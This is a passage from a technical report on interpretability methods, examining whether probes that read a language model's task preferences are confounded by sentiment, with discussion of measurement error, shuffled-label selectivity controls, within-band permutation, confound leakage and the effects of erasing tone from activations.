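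More flexible statistics still require good measurement. *Statistical quantification of confounding bias in predictive modelling* (Spisak, 2021) proposes a test of whether a confounder could fully account for a model's predictions. The test controls false positives even when the relationships are nonlinear, but it uses the confounder as measured. So with enough tasks, it would reject full confounding in the worked case, even though true sentiment explains the entire correlation.

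### Where sentiment directions go wrong

Researchers estimate a sentiment direction from labelled texts, which introduces further sources of error. Random labelling mistakes do little harm. If such mistakes affect 10 percent of the texts in each class, the difference between the two class means shrinks by a fifth but still points the same way. Systematic mistakes do change the direction. If raters mark polite complaints as positive, for example, the direction will partly track politeness.

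Labels from a language model can also depend on the wording of the instructions. *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* compared four prompts for classifying film reviews. The accuracy of a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters ranged from 79.2 to 87.8 percent. The prompt that worked worst for this model worked best for one with half a billion parameters.

Most datasets labelled for sentiment consist of reviews or tweets, whereas preference experiments use requests. A review usually expresses its writer's opinion, but a cheerful request may ask for a scathing product review, and a polite one may ask for help with fraud. A sentiment direction that works on reviews could therefore track the subject of a request when researchers want to measure its tone.

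Even among texts that express opinions, some of the signal does not transfer. The same study trained classifiers to improve the models' own sentiment judgements by adding scores along eight emotion directions. On tweets, the emotion scores raised accuracy by 6.26 points for the smaller model and 1.55 for the larger. When the researchers applied the classifiers unchanged to 20,000 Amazon reviews, the scores raised accuracy by only 0.52 points for the smaller model and lowered it by 0.30 for the larger. The classifiers were still over 92 percent accurate, mostly because they could use the models' own judgements.

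The preference vector also depends on the collection of texts. Gilg and colleagues refitted Gemma's utilities and probe five times, leaving out one source of tasks each time. The utilities of the remaining tasks correlated with the original ones at 0.931 or more, but the lowest cosine between the new and original probe directions was 0.705, when they left out Alpaca. Researchers could run the same check on a sentiment direction by leaving out each source of labelled text in turn.

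Even within one layer of one model, a sentiment direction depends on how it is built. *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* compared the difference between positive and negative texts with a valence direction derived from emotion labels on Reddit comments. The cosines between the two were only 0.04 to 0.23, but rose to between 0.55 and 0.72 after the researchers removed the main component of variation in neutral text from the emotion directions. Adding the unadjusted valence direction to the activations moved the models' sentiment judgements less than the strongest of 50 random directions did, whereas adding the adjusted one moved them more. Projecting out the unadjusted direction would therefore have removed a poor measure of sentiment.

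A method can also work in one model and fail in another. Radwan and colleagues built the same kind of valence axis in 14 language models. It correlated above 0.85 with a behavioural measure of valence in Mistral-7B and all six sizes of Qwen3. A 27-billion-parameter Gemma model was in a middle group, and three older small models, including one from the Pythia family, showed no detectable relationship. The failure in Pythia probably comes from the method, since Tigges and colleagues found a sentiment direction with strong effects in that family.

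Many sentiment directions come from activations averaged over a whole text, but the preference vector comes from the token that closes the user's turn. If the model encodes sentiment differently at that token, a direction built from averages will miss some of it. The sentiment direction should come from the same token and layer as the preference probe, or at least pass a test of whether it detects sentiment there.

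The most basic error is to rate the sentiment of a task's words when the worry is that the probe tracks the model's own valence, which can change while the words stay the same. Gilg and colleagues paired 500 harmful tasks with harmless rewrites on the same topics and had Gemma process answers that carried out each task. With no persona prompt, the preference probe scored the harmful tasks an average of 4.52 points lower than the harmless ones. Under a prompt for an evil persona, it scored them 1.15 points higher. A sentiment score for the task's text would be the same in both conditions, so controlling for it could not remove whatever changed inside the model.

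Measures of internal valence may respond to how a text announces an outcome as well as to the outcome itself. In the maze experiments by Li and colleagues, announcing a bad outcome to Qwen3-4B shifted its activations by about 3.4 units along the direction that separates good outcomes from bad ones. Adding a shift of that size changed 3.8 percent of the model's actions, compared with at most 1 percent for any of eight random directions. The position along this direction is therefore an imperfect measure of how good the outcome is.

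### Correlations with human ratings

Recent replications show that a valence direction can differ from human judgement. In *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026) repeated an earlier study of emotion in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 on two open models. For each of 171 emotions, they averaged a model's activations over nine short stories whose characters feel the emotion without naming it. They removed the main components of variation in neutral stories, then found the direction along which the 171 averages vary most. At the best layer, the emotions' positions along this direction correlated with human valence ratings at 0.83 in Gemma-4-E4B and 0.76 in Apertus-8B. The correlation for Claude was 0.81.

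If these numbers were correlations between measured and true sentiment across tasks, controlling for the direction would leave false partial correlations of 0.45 and 0.53 in the worked case. But neither the correlations nor their squares, 0.69 and 0.58, are reliabilities, for several reasons:

- *Averaging.* Each data point is an average over nine stories. A single text has more noise, so its score is probably less reliable.
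- *Range.* The 171 emotions run from misery to bliss. Tasks may vary much less in tone, which lowers reliability even if the error stays the same size. A reliability of 0.69 would fall to 0.36 if the standard deviation of true sentiment were half as large.
- *Selection.* The figures come from the best of 31 layers in Apertus and 40 in Gemma, which makes them somewhat optimistic.
- *Errors in the ratings.* The human ratings of emotion words contain noise of their own, which lowers the correlations and makes the directions look worse than they are.
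- *Validity.* Reliability concerns random error. A direction could give almost the same score to every rewording of a text and still measure politeness.

Most of these points suggest that a single task's sentiment score is less accurate than the main reported correlations imply. Researchers need to estimate the scores' reliability on the task descriptions themselves.

The choice of layer can matter more than any of this. In Gemma, the correlation was 0.83 at layer 16 and 0.14 at layer 17. Controlling for a direction that correlates with true sentiment at 0.14 would leave the correlation of 0.72 in the worked case almost unchanged. In Apertus, the correlation stayed near zero through the first half of the network, then rose sharply. At layer 20 it was 0.62 for stories written by Apertus and 0.20 for stories written by Gemma.

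Van der Ben and colleagues conclude that information about valence was still present after the sudden drop in Gemma, since the overall arrangement of the emotions was similar before and after it. The drop occurred because the direction of greatest variation no longer aligned with valence. Researchers who choose a direction this way therefore have to check it against ratings at the layer where they use it.

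### Errors that the regression adds

Even with a perfect sentiment score, removing sentiment can distort the results, as researchers found when they removed a different confound from brain scans. Snoek, Miletić and Scholte (2018), in *How to control for confounds in decoding analyses of neuroimaging data*, predicted the sex of 217 people from brain scans while controlling for brain size. They regressed brain size out of every measurement using all the participants before dividing them into training and test groups. In many of the analyses, accuracy fell significantly below chance.

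The reason is easiest to see when the variable that researchers remove is also the one they try to predict, as in a refit test for sentiment. Let x be one number in the edited activations and z the sentiment score, both with their averages subtracted. If researchers fit the edit on all the texts, the products xz sum to zero over the whole collection. It follows that

Σ xz over the training texts = −Σ xz over the test texts.

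Any chance relationship in the training texts is reversed in the test texts, so a new sentiment probe that learns it in training will apply it in the wrong direction in testing. Snoek and colleagues simulated data with no real signal and got 0 percent accuracy when the confounder matched the target perfectly and the data had 1,000 features. The bias was smaller with fewer features or a weaker match.

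A sentiment probe that scores below chance after erasure is a sign of a faulty procedure. The bias that lowers the score can also hide sentiment that remains, or make a preference probe look more dependent on sentiment than it is. Snoek and colleagues suggest that this bias may explain why researchers in an earlier brain study could no longer predict which rule participants were following after controlling for reaction time.

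Their solution is to fit the regression on the training data alone and apply it to the test data. This restored above-chance accuracy for the brain scans and chance accuracy for the simulated data without signal. The journal version (2019) concludes that, of the methods tested, only this one appears to control for confounds properly. A refit test needs separate sets of texts for fitting the eraser, training the new probe and testing that probe, as in Razdan and Balamurugan's experiment.

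Discarding data until the confounder and the target no longer correlate has the opposite bias. When Snoek and colleagues did this, they tended to remove the cases that were hardest to classify. In one simulation, the classifier had been wrong about 75 percent of the discarded cases and 20 percent of the rest. Researchers who drop tasks from a pool until sentiment and utility are uncorrelated may inflate their probe's accuracy in the same way.

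*Confound-leakage* (Hamdan, Love and colleagues, 2022) shows that regressing out a confounder can also put information about it into the data. Suppose a feature is always 0 or 1, and averages 0.50 in positive texts and 0.52 in negative ones. Subtracting each group's average leaves −0.50 and 0.50 in the positive texts, and −0.52 and 0.48 in the negative ones. Both groups now average zero, so a linear probe finds nothing. But a decision tree, which splits data at chosen thresholds, can identify every text's label because the two groups have no values in common.

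Hamdan and colleagues found what looks like the same effect when they used speech features to distinguish adults with and without attention deficit hyperactivity disorder in a sample of 126. Regressing out age, sex, education and depression scores raised the AUC of a nonlinear classifier from 0.71 to 0.86. When they randomly shuffled each speech feature among the participants before regressing out depression scores, the AUC was still 0.84. The shuffled features contained no information about the disorder, so the classifier must have picked up the depression scores that the regression had added to them.

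An increase in accuracy after residualization is a warning sign of leakage, although it can also mean that the regression has removed noise. Shuffling the features before residualizing is a useful check, but it can miss leakage, as it did in one simulation where the confounder was the only link between feature and target. A more sensitive check is to predict the target from the part of each feature that the regression attributes to the confounder. If these parts predict the target better than the original features do, leakage is likely. Hamdan and colleagues know of no procedure that can rule leakage out.

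Subtracting a function of each text's true sentiment score can leak that score into the edited activation, because the edited activation then depends on it. Linear models, including a ridge probe for preferences, are probably safe from this leakage. Nonlinear probes that look for leftover sentiment are at greater risk, especially since models often compute activations at low numerical precision, one of the conditions that favoured leakage in simulations. A fitted LEACE map needs only the activation, so it cannot add information about a text's sentiment that the activation did not already contain.

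## What control tasks and selectivity can and cannot show

Control tasks check whether a probe might be scoring well by memorising its training labels. They don't use sentiment scores, so errors in measuring sentiment can't distort them, but for the same reason they can't show whether a probe relies on sentiment.

### The original experiment

For their control task, Hewitt and Liang assigned every word in the vocabulary a random part-of-speech tag, drawn from the 45 real tags in roughly their real proportions. Each word kept its tag regardless of context, so if "run" drew the adjective tag, it counted as an adjective in every sentence. They tested the real and control probes on new sentences and defined selectivity as the real probe's accuracy minus the control probe's. Except by chance, a probe can get a random tag right only by identifying the word and applying the tag it learned for that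 word in training. It can't do this for words that weren't in the training data.

They did the same for a second task, finding the word that each word depends on grammatically. In the control version, each word in the vocabulary attached at random to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last. These are the results for the first layer of ELMo, an early language model:

| Task | Probe | Real accuracy | Control accuracy | Selectivity |
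|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Parts of speech | nonlinear, one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Grammatical links | bilinear | 89.0% | 82.4% | 6.6 |
| Grammatical links | nonlinear, one hidden layer | 92.3% | 93.0% | −0.7 |

In part-of-speech tagging, the nonlinear probe was only 0.1 points more accurate than the linear one, but it memorised far more random tags. Its small advantage may therefore come from the probe's own capacity. Cutting its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 lowered its accuracy on the random tags to 80.6 percent, but lowered its accuracy on the real tags by only 0.1 points. Even the linear probe learned most of the random tags, so making a probe linear does not prevent memorisation.

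Low selectivity does not prove that a nonlinear probe is wrong. Nonlinear probes were still the most accurate at predicting grammatical links after Hewitt and Liang tuned them for selectivity. Hewitt and Liang also acknowledge that a bilinear probe may be unable to extract some syntactic information.

### Adapting selectivity to utilities

Tikhomirova and Wulff (2026), in *Where meaning lives*, used shuffled values as the control for 58 properties of words, including valence, in ten models, one of which was Gemma-3-27B. They trained ridge probes on samples of 4,000 words and defined selectivity as the share of variance explained with the real ratings minus the share explained with shuffled ones,

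R²(real) − R²(shuffled).

This looks like Hewitt and Liang's measure but no longer tests for memorisation. Their control probe could use what it had memorised because a word such as "run" had the same random tag in training and testing. In the pool that Gilg and colleagues used, the training and test tasks are different, and after shuffling, the utility of a training task does not predict the utility of a test task. The control score is therefore near zero whatever the probe's capacity, even if the probe has memorised every training utility, and selectivity is about equal to the ordinary held-out score. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, notes that control tasks suit properties of words and that it is less clear how to apply them to properties of whole sentences.

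Jiang ran a control of this kind on the networks that track parity, shuffling whole label sequences among the input sequences. The control probes' mean accuracy stayed between 0.498 and 0.502, where guessing gives 0.500, while the real probes scored almost 1. Testing on new sequences had already ruled out simple memorisation.

Using R² can also inflate selectivity when a probe overfits. In Tikhomirova and Wulff's study, R² with shuffled ratings ranged from −0.58 to −0.01. A negative value means that the predictions were worse than always guessing the average, which happens when a probe fits noise in its training data. Selectivity is calculated by subtracting this value, so it rises more when a probe overfits the shuffled ratings more. Hewitt and Liang meant selectivity to penalise such flexibility. Researchers can avoid the problem by using correlations, which stay near zero on average with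 shuffled ratings, however much the predictions vary.

### A probe that reads only tone

Suppose the activations contain a request's tone T but no information about how much the model values the task. Utility is partly a matter of tone,

u = 0.8T + 0.6e,

where T and e each have variance 1, and e is unrelated to anything in the activations. A probe trained on these utilities learns to read tone, and its predictions correlate with held-out utilities at 0.8.

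If we then shuffle the utilities among all the tasks and train and test the probe again, a task's tone no longer predicts its assigned utility. The correlation falls to about 0, typically within 0.06 of zero with 1,000 test tasks. Selectivity is therefore 0.8 − 0 = 0.8, a high score, even though the probe uses only tone.

Shuffling breaks the link between utility and everything in the activations, including tone, topic, harmlessness and value. If T stood for the value the model places on a task, every number in the example would be the same. A selectivity of 0.8 is therefore no evidence about whether the probe reads tone or value.

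Other versions of the measure give the same verdict. *Type and Complexity Signals in Multilingual Question Representations* (2025) defines selectivity for regression as the proportional fall in squared error,

(error with shuffled labels − error with real labels) / error with shuffled labels,

and treats values above 0.5 as a sign of "genuine" linguistic patterns. If the shuffled probe does no better than guessing the mean, the tone-only probe gets 0.64.

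Barez and colleagues write in their survey that high selectivity means a probe succeeds "because the representation genuinely encodes the target property". For the tone-only probe, this is true only in a weak sense. The activations represent tone, which predicts utility, so a reader who takes the target property to be value would be misled. The survey's warning about spurious correlates therefore applies equally to probes with high selectivity.

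Researchers often infer too much from shuffled-label results. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) reports that probes for the correctness of medical answers had AUCs of 0.71 to 0.77 with real labels and an average of 0.488 with shuffled ones. It concludes that the probes detect correctness, "not spurious structure in the hidden states". But if correct answers differed from incorrect ones in length or vocabulary, shuffling would also have broken the link between the labels and those features. Tikhomirova and Wulff likewise present selectivity as a control for correlations with unrelated properties of words. But if pleasant words are more common than unpleasant ones, a valence probe could rely partly on word frequency and still be highly selective.

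*Reading Between the Tokens* (2026) draws a more limited conclusion in places. The researchers trained a "value probe" to predict political parties from activations, and it beat controls with shuffled labels and with random weights. They take this as support for "meaningful party-associated structure", which is a fair description because such controls can establish only an association with party.

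*Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) accurately describes what shuffling the training labels shows, which is whether a probe's performance depends on the match between labels and activations or could come from the balance of labels and the fitting procedure alone. To guard against shortcuts, the study uses other measures, such as leaving whole types of scenario out of training.

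That study shuffles the training labels but not the test labels, which can make single runs misleading. In the tone-only example, a probe retrained on shuffled utilities would still depend on tone, because the activations contain nothing else. It would give tone a tiny weight, positive or negative by chance. Correlation ignores the size of the weight, so each run would score either 0.8 or −0.8 against the real test utilities, and only the average over many runs would be near zero. Real activations contain many features, which makes scores vary less between runs, but this variation may still help explain why one of the medical probes reached an AUC of 0.622 with shuffled training labels.

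Another likely reason is that 0.622 comes from the best layer, and selecting the best layer favours lucky results. Selecting the best layer for the shuffled probes in the same way gives a fairer baseline than the theoretical 0.5.

Shuffled controls can also reveal when a probe has learned only which labels are common. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) tested whether probes could recover the answers to simple tasks from activations, and counted a prediction as correct if the answer was among the probe's top ten. On the task of naming an object's colour, which had only about eight possible answers, nonlinear probes scored at least 0.82 in all six models, but the control probes did about as well. In one Llama model, the control scored higher, at 0.882 against 0.824. This particular error would not inflate a preference probe's correlation with the real utilities, because a probe that always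 predicted the average utility would have no correlation with them.

### Objections to selectivity itself

Hewitt and Liang reasoned that only the probe can learn a control task, since the model that produced the activations never saw the random labels. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, tested this assumption on GPT-2. They compared a logistic probe and a nonlinear probe with a method that trains a sequence of vectors to place before the text, so that the language model itself does the classification. They ran the part-of-speech control task with all three, then repeated it on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights:

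| Method | Control accuracy, trained GPT-2 | Control accuracy, random weights |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic probe | 48.75% | 35.76% |
| Nonlinear probe | 69.58% | 45.71% |
| Trained prompt | 74.48% | 7.66% |

Control accuracy depends on the activations as well as the probe, including how easily a probe can identify the word from them. When the model's weights were changed, control accuracy fell for all three methods and collapsed for the trained prompt.

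The best method also depended on which of the two probe checks was used. The trained prompt had the lowest selectivity on the trained model, 19.80 points compared with 40.81 for the logistic probe. But on the random model, it got 13.14 percent of the real tags right, barely more than the 12.58 percent it would get by always choosing the most common tag, while the logistic probe got 38.84 percent. By this second check, the trained prompt learned the least on its own.

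The same dependence complicates comparisons between layers. In Hewitt and Liang's experiment, a linear probe on ELMo's second layer was 96.6 percent accurate, slightly less than one on the first layer, but its selectivity was higher, at 31.4. They suggest that word identity is harder to read from the second layer. Selectivity can thus rise from one layer to the next even if the later layer represents the property of interest no more clearly.

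*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) proposes changing the activations instead of the labels. A control function c discards part of each activation R, and researchers measure how much information about the target T disappears:

gain = I(T; R) − I(T; c(R)),

where I is mutual information, the amount that one variable reveals about another. The gain can't be negative, because processing an activation can't add information to it. If c replaces each activation with a fixed vector for its word, for instance, the gain measures what the context contributes. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) shows that controlling the labels and controlling the activations are equivalent as long as the control is random.

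A control function designed for tone would be more useful here. If c kept only the tone in each activation, the gain for the tone-only probe would be zero, because the rest of the activation would add no information about utility. But it is hard to find a function that keeps all the tone and nothing else.

Another alternative is to estimate description length, the length of the message needed to transmit all the labels to someone who already has the activations. It reflects both the probe's errors and its complexity, so a property that a simple probe can read accurately gets a short message. Belinkov reports that this measure shows the extra complexity probes need for control tasks. It doesn't help rule out a sentiment confound, because tone is among the easiest properties to read, so a preference probe that relied on tone would look both simple and accurate.

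### Controls aimed at a particular confound

A control can detect a confound if it preserves the confound's link with the labels and removes their other links. In *Excess Separability*, Braun (2026) proposes a related approach for probes that detect whether a model saw a set of test questions in training. Such a probe learns to separate two sets of texts and, as Braun notes, will use any difference between them. If one set is newer, differences in topic and style may be enough. Braun therefore calls for two controls: a task with random labels and the strongest classifier that researchers can build from the surface differences. For preference probes, the second control could be the best prediction of utility from sentiment scores alone. A text encoder would provide a broader control.

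Estimates of such controls also contain error. When Braun recalculated one correction with different random splits of the data, it varied 1.30 to 1.56 times as much as the null distribution used to test the result. Accounting for this variation raised the only significant p-value from 0.0075 to 0.0745. A small gap between a preference probe and its sentiment control could lose significance in the same way.

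Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, designed label controls for a single confound. They had two models reason step by step through questions from 25 tasks and recorded the activation at each token of the reasoning. They then inserted each activation into a run in which the model had to answer immediately, and labelled it "recovering" if the answer came out right and "failed" otherwise. Linear probes could predict these labels for new questions. But activations from early in the reasoning were more likely to work, so a probe might only have detected an activation's position. They trained two kinds of control probe:

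- *Origin control.* All activations at the same position get one random label. A probe can learn these labels only by working out where an activation comes from. This is Hewitt and Liang's procedure with positions in place of words.
- *Within-position control.* The real labels stay at their positions, but the researchers shuffle them among the questions. Every position keeps its true success rate, so a probe can still do well by detecting position, but nothing else predicts the labels.

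The average AUCs, where guessing gives 0.5, were as follows:

| Labels | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 0.836 | 0.796 |
| Origin control | 0.615 | 0.599 |
| Within-position control | 0.552 | 0.532 |

Mean within-position selectivity was 0.284 for Llama and 0.263 for Qwen, and was positive for all 50 probes. A probe that only detected position would have scored about the same on the real and shuffled labels. Predicting from the success rate at each position scored only 0.03 to 0.05 above chance, so the real probes must have used something besides position.

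This conclusion applies only to position. Some questions may be easier than others and have more recovering activations at every position. The shuffle also destroys that pattern because it moves labels between questions. A probe that detected easy questions would therefore have positive within-position selectivity.

### Shuffling utilities within bands of tone

The within-position control could be adapted to sentiment by replacing positions with bands of tone. The version below was constructed for this report and is not a published experiment. It has a precedent in statistics called restricted permutation. *Using permutations to detect, quantify and correct for confounding* (2018) describes this as shuffling the outcome separately within each group defined by the confounders, such as young men or older women.

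1. Score the tone of every task with ratings made independently of the model's activations.
2. Sort the training tasks by score and divide them into equal bands. With 4,000 tasks, 20 bands would hold 200 each. Use the same boundaries for the test tasks.
3. Train a probe on the real utilities and record its correlation with the test utilities.
4. Within each band, shuffle the utilities among the tasks, keeping training and test tasks separate.
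5. Train the same kind of probe on the shuffled utilities, with the same penalty, and record its correlation with the shuffled test utilities.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 many times. Within-band selectivity is the real score minus the average shuffled score. For a p-value, count the shuffled scores at least as high as the real one, add 1, and divide by the number of shuffles plus 1.

When the control task swaps utilities only among equally pleasant tasks, a control probe can still predict them from tone and scores about 0.8. The tone-only probe's selectivity is therefore close to zero, and it fails the test.

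For comparison, suppose the activations also contain a second feature V, unrelated to tone, and that

u = 0.5T + 0.7V + noise,

where all three variables T, V and u have variance 1. The real probe scores 0.86. Shuffling within bands destroys the link with V and keeps the link with tone, so the control scores 0.5 and selectivity is 0.36. An ordinary shuffle would have given selectivities of 0.80 for the tone-only probe and 0.86 for this one, which hardly distinguishes them.

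A clearly positive result shows that the probe uses information about utility that differs between tasks with the same tone score. That information could be the value the model places on a task, but it could also be harmlessness, topic or emotional intensity. The result would rule out measured tone as the whole explanation, but it wouldn't show which of these the probe uses.

If the bands are too wide, tone still varies within them, and the shuffle destroys part of its link with utility. The control score is then too low and the tone-only probe appears to pass. When tone follows a normal distribution, the errors are:

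| Number of equal bands | Control score of the tone-only probe | False selectivity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary shuffle) | 0.00 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.29 |
| 5 | 0.72 | 0.08 |
| 10 | 0.77 | 0.03 |
| 20 | 0.79 | 0.01 |

*Local permutation tests for conditional independence* (2026) makes the general point that shuffling within bins of a continuous variable controls false positives only approximately, and only if the bins are fine and the distributions of the other variables change smoothly with that variable.

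Very narrow bands cause the opposite error. On average, a random shuffle leaves one task per band with its original utility. This is negligible in bands of 200 tasks, but in bands of two it affects half the data, so the control probe can still learn from whatever real link between V and utility remains.

Narrow bands can't compensate for a noisy sentiment score, because tasks with equal scores may still differ in true tone. If the score correlates with true tone at 0.9, the tone-only probe's control score falls to 0.65 however narrow the bands are, giving a false selectivity of 0.15. At a correlation of 0.8, the false selectivity is 0.29, as large as with only two bands.

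Testing the control probes against the real test utilities reduces both errors. A probe can learn to read tone even from a weakened link between tone and utility. In the tone-only example, that probe would predict the real utilities at nearly 0.8, leaving almost no false selectivity. This works less well if the activations also encode the features that caused the sentiment scorer's mistakes, such as the word "killer" in a recipe request, because the control probe then learns to reproduce those mistakes. If the score correlates with true tone at 0.8, a control probe that predicted the mistakes perfectly would predict the real utilities at only 0.64.

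The size of within-band selectivity is harder to interpret than its sign. Suppose the activations contain harmlessness but not tone, the two correlate at 0.8, and utility equals harmlessness. The real probe scores 1, and the control scores 0.64 on the shuffled utilities because harmlessness still predicts the part of them that depends on tone. The real probe doesn't read tone at all, so the control's 0.64 doesn't measure how much of the real probe's score comes from reading tone. According to *Causality-based tests to detect the influence of confounders* (2019), restricted permutation can give biased estimates of a confounder's influence for classifiers too.

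Researchers could also shuffle within combinations of tone and another suspected confound. Crossing 20 bands of tone with the five collections in Gilg and colleagues' pool would leave an average of 40 training tasks per group. But the groups would be very uneven, because competition problems are mostly close to neutral and harmful requests rarely have a positive tone. Where a group has only one or two tasks, shuffling changes little or nothing, so the test loses its power to separate the probe's use of tone from its use of anything else.

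## How erasing tone can remove value information

Unlike shuffled-label controls, erasing sentiment changes the activations, and it can remove information about value along with tone. A preference probe may then do worse even if it never relied on tone, and researchers who see the drop may wrongly conclude that it did.

### The correlation ceiling

Let a task's sentiment s and its utility u each have mean 0 and variance 1, and let r be the correlation between them. Utility then splits into a part that sentiment predicts and a remainder:

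u = rs + √(1 − r²) e,

where e has variance 1 and no correlation with s. Now take any score p that has no correlation with s. Its correlation with utility is

Corr(p, u) = r · Corr(p, s) + √(1 − r²) · Corr(p, e) = √(1 − r²) · Corr(p, e).

No correlation can exceed 1, so the correlation between p and utility is at most √(1 − r²). To reach this maximum, p must rank the tasks exactly as e does.

| Correlation of sentiment with utility | Ceiling for a score without sentiment | Share of the variance in utility |
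|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.954 | 91% |
| 0.5 | 0.866 | 75% |
| 0.7 | 0.714 | 51% |
| 0.8 | 0.600 | 36% |
| 0.9 | 0.436 | 19% |

Suppose that utility and sentiment correlate at r = 0.7 and that a probe reads utility without error. The probe's scores then also correlate with sentiment at 0.7. Once researchers remove sentiment, the best possible correlation with utility is 0.714. The probe loses almost half of the variance it explained, even though its original scores were accurate.

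An imperfect probe's correlation with utility can fall further. If a probe correlates with utility at 0.867, as Gemma's does, and its errors are unrelated to tone, regressing tone out of its scores lowers the correlation to 0.56 and the variance explained from 75 to 31 percent. This drop does not prove that more than half of the probe's success came from detecting tone.

The ceiling applies to every linear probe trained on activations that linearly guard the sentiment score, because such a probe's scores have zero covariance with sentiment. Making the activations fully independent of sentiment can lower the ceiling but not raise it. The ceiling becomes √(1 − η²), where η² is the share of the variance in utility that sentiment explains, linearly or not. In the earlier example of a model that prefers neutral tasks, sentiment completely determines utility, so this ceiling is zero.

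Researchers can correct for the ceiling by dividing the remaining correlation by it. This gives the partial correlation between the probe's score and utility, which is 1 for the perfect probe and 0.78 for the one that started at 0.867. The partial correlation is a fairer summary than the raw drop, but researchers still can't tell from it why tone and utility correlate.

### Two worlds with the same covariances

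Imagine two worlds in which tone and utility correlate at 0.7. In the first, the model likes pleasant wording:

u = 0.7s + 0.714v,

where v is the merit of the request's content and has no relation to tone. In the second, the model ignores wording altogether, but people describe good things more warmly:

s = 0.7u + 0.714n,

where n is the part of a writer's word choice that has nothing to do with utility.

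Suppose the activations contain s and u, and all variables are normally distributed. The covariances are then the same in both worlds, so LEACE makes the same edit in both. It leaves u − 0.7s, and a new preference probe correlates with utility at 0.714 in either world.

In the first world, this remainder equals 0.714v, which is the merit of the content and what the researchers wanted to isolate. In the second, it equals 0.51u − 0.50n, a mixture of value and the writer's word choice in almost equal parts.

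Suppose two tasks both have a utility of 1, but one is neutral in tone (s = 0) and the other is warm (s = 1.4). After the edit, the neutral task still scores 1 and the warm task scores 0.02. In the first world, the drop is informative because nearly all of the warm task's utility comes from its wording. In the second, the drop is an error because the model values both tasks equally for their content, and one happens to be described more warmly.

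No statistical analysis of these data can distinguish the two worlds, because tone and utility have the same joint distribution in both. A nonlinear eraser would not help. The worlds differ only in that rewriting a task in a gloomier tone, without changing its content, lowers utility in the first and leaves it unchanged in the second.

### Confounder, mediator and component

Tone is a confounder in the second world, and removing it is the right treatment for a probe that reads only tone, whose correlation with utility falls to zero. But removing tone also lowers the correlation for a probe that reads value correctly, possibly by more than the ceiling requires. In the earlier two-number example, where tone and harmlessness correlate at 0.8 and utility equals harmlessness, a harmlessness probe's correlation with utility falls from 1 to 0.6. This assumes that the activations also hold tone as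 a separate number, which LEACE uses to restore part of what it deletes. If harmlessness is the only number, it carries all the covariance with tone, so any edit that erases tone must also delete harmlessness, and the correlation falls from 1 to 0.

Tone is a mediator if the model uses it to assign value, for instance if the model avoids harmful requests but recognises them only by their grim wording. Tone then predicts utility perfectly, and erasing it leaves nothing to predict. Researchers who make this mistake, which statisticians call overadjustment, might conclude that the model has no preferences about harm when they have removed the information those preferences are based on.

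If tone is a component of value, the model values pleasantness for its own sake. When people like desserts partly for their sweetness, that liking is a real preference, and regressing sweetness out of their ratings would leave only their opinions about everything else. Regressing out tone suits a study of whether the model values anything besides tone, but in a study of whether a probe tracks what the model values, it removes some of the information the probe should track.

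Some evidence suggests that a positive or negative internal state influences choice, which would make it a mediator or a component. In Berg and Kaiser's experiment with two imaginary zones, adding valence shifted the model's later choice, and did so about as much when the passages described another person's visit. It also changed the model's predictions about someone who had never been to either zone. Berg and Kaiser infer that the model attaches the valence to the zone rather than storing it as a record of its own experience. A stored judgement of how good an option is would behave the same way, so erasing valence from such a model could erase the judgement.

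This influence depends on training. In OLMo-2-32B, an open model with published checkpoints, it was nearly absent from the base model and still small after fine-tuning on example answers. Most of it appeared during direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Erasing valence could therefore do almost no harm in a base model but remove a cause of choice from the chat model built on it.

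### Emotion concepts and preference in Claude

The most detailed evidence on how emotion representations relate to preference comes from Anthropic's study of Claude Sonnet 4.5, *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026). Van der Ben and colleagues repeated this study on open models. Its 171 emotion vectors also come from activations averaged over short stories, with 1,200 stories for each emotion.

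The researchers wrote 64 activities, ranging from being trusted with something important to helping someone defraud elderly people of their savings. For all 4,032 ordered pairs, they asked the model which activity it would prefer and compared the scores it gave to the answers "A" and "B". They used these comparisons to calculate an Elo rating for each activity, as chess federations do for players. Being trusted with something important got 2,465, formatting data into tables got 1,374, and helping with the fraud got 583.

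In a separate step, they asked the model how it would feel about each activity and measured the emotion vectors at the words that described it. Activation of the "blissful" vector correlated with the ratings at 0.71, and "hostile" at −0.74. These are prominent examples out of 171 emotions, so most probably correlate less strongly. By the formula above, a score with no correlation to "blissful" could correlate with the ratings at no more than about 0.70.

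To test for a causal effect, Sofroniew and colleagues divided the activities into two groups of 32. They added an emotion vector to the activations at the words of one group, left the other group unchanged, and repeated all the comparisons. Adding "blissful" raised the ratings of the altered activities by an average of 212 points, and adding "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that had been chosen half the time would be chosen 77 percent of the time after the "blissful" shift and 15 percent after the "hostile" one. Across the 35 emotions they tested, the shift in ratings correlated at 0.85 with the emotion's original correlation with preference.

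These results make it unlikely that valence is only a confounder in Claude. If it merely accompanied preference, adding it should not have changed the ratings in such an orderly way. The experiment is less informative about how much valence contributes in ordinary use, because the added vectors were large, half the average length of an activation. It also doesn't show whether valence is a mediator or a component of preference. The added vector may have changed how the model understood an activity, or it may have been part of the preference itself.

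In another of their experiments, a user reported feeling really great after taking Tylenol and asked for help getting more. When the dose in the message rose from a safe 1,000 milligrams to a dangerous 8,000, the "terrified" vector became more active in the later layers, especially at the last token before the reply. The wording was equally cheerful in both versions, so the difference must come from what the model inferred about the dose. An eraser that deleted this vector as unwanted affect would delete some of the model's assessment of danger.

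### One axis for value, sentiment and truth

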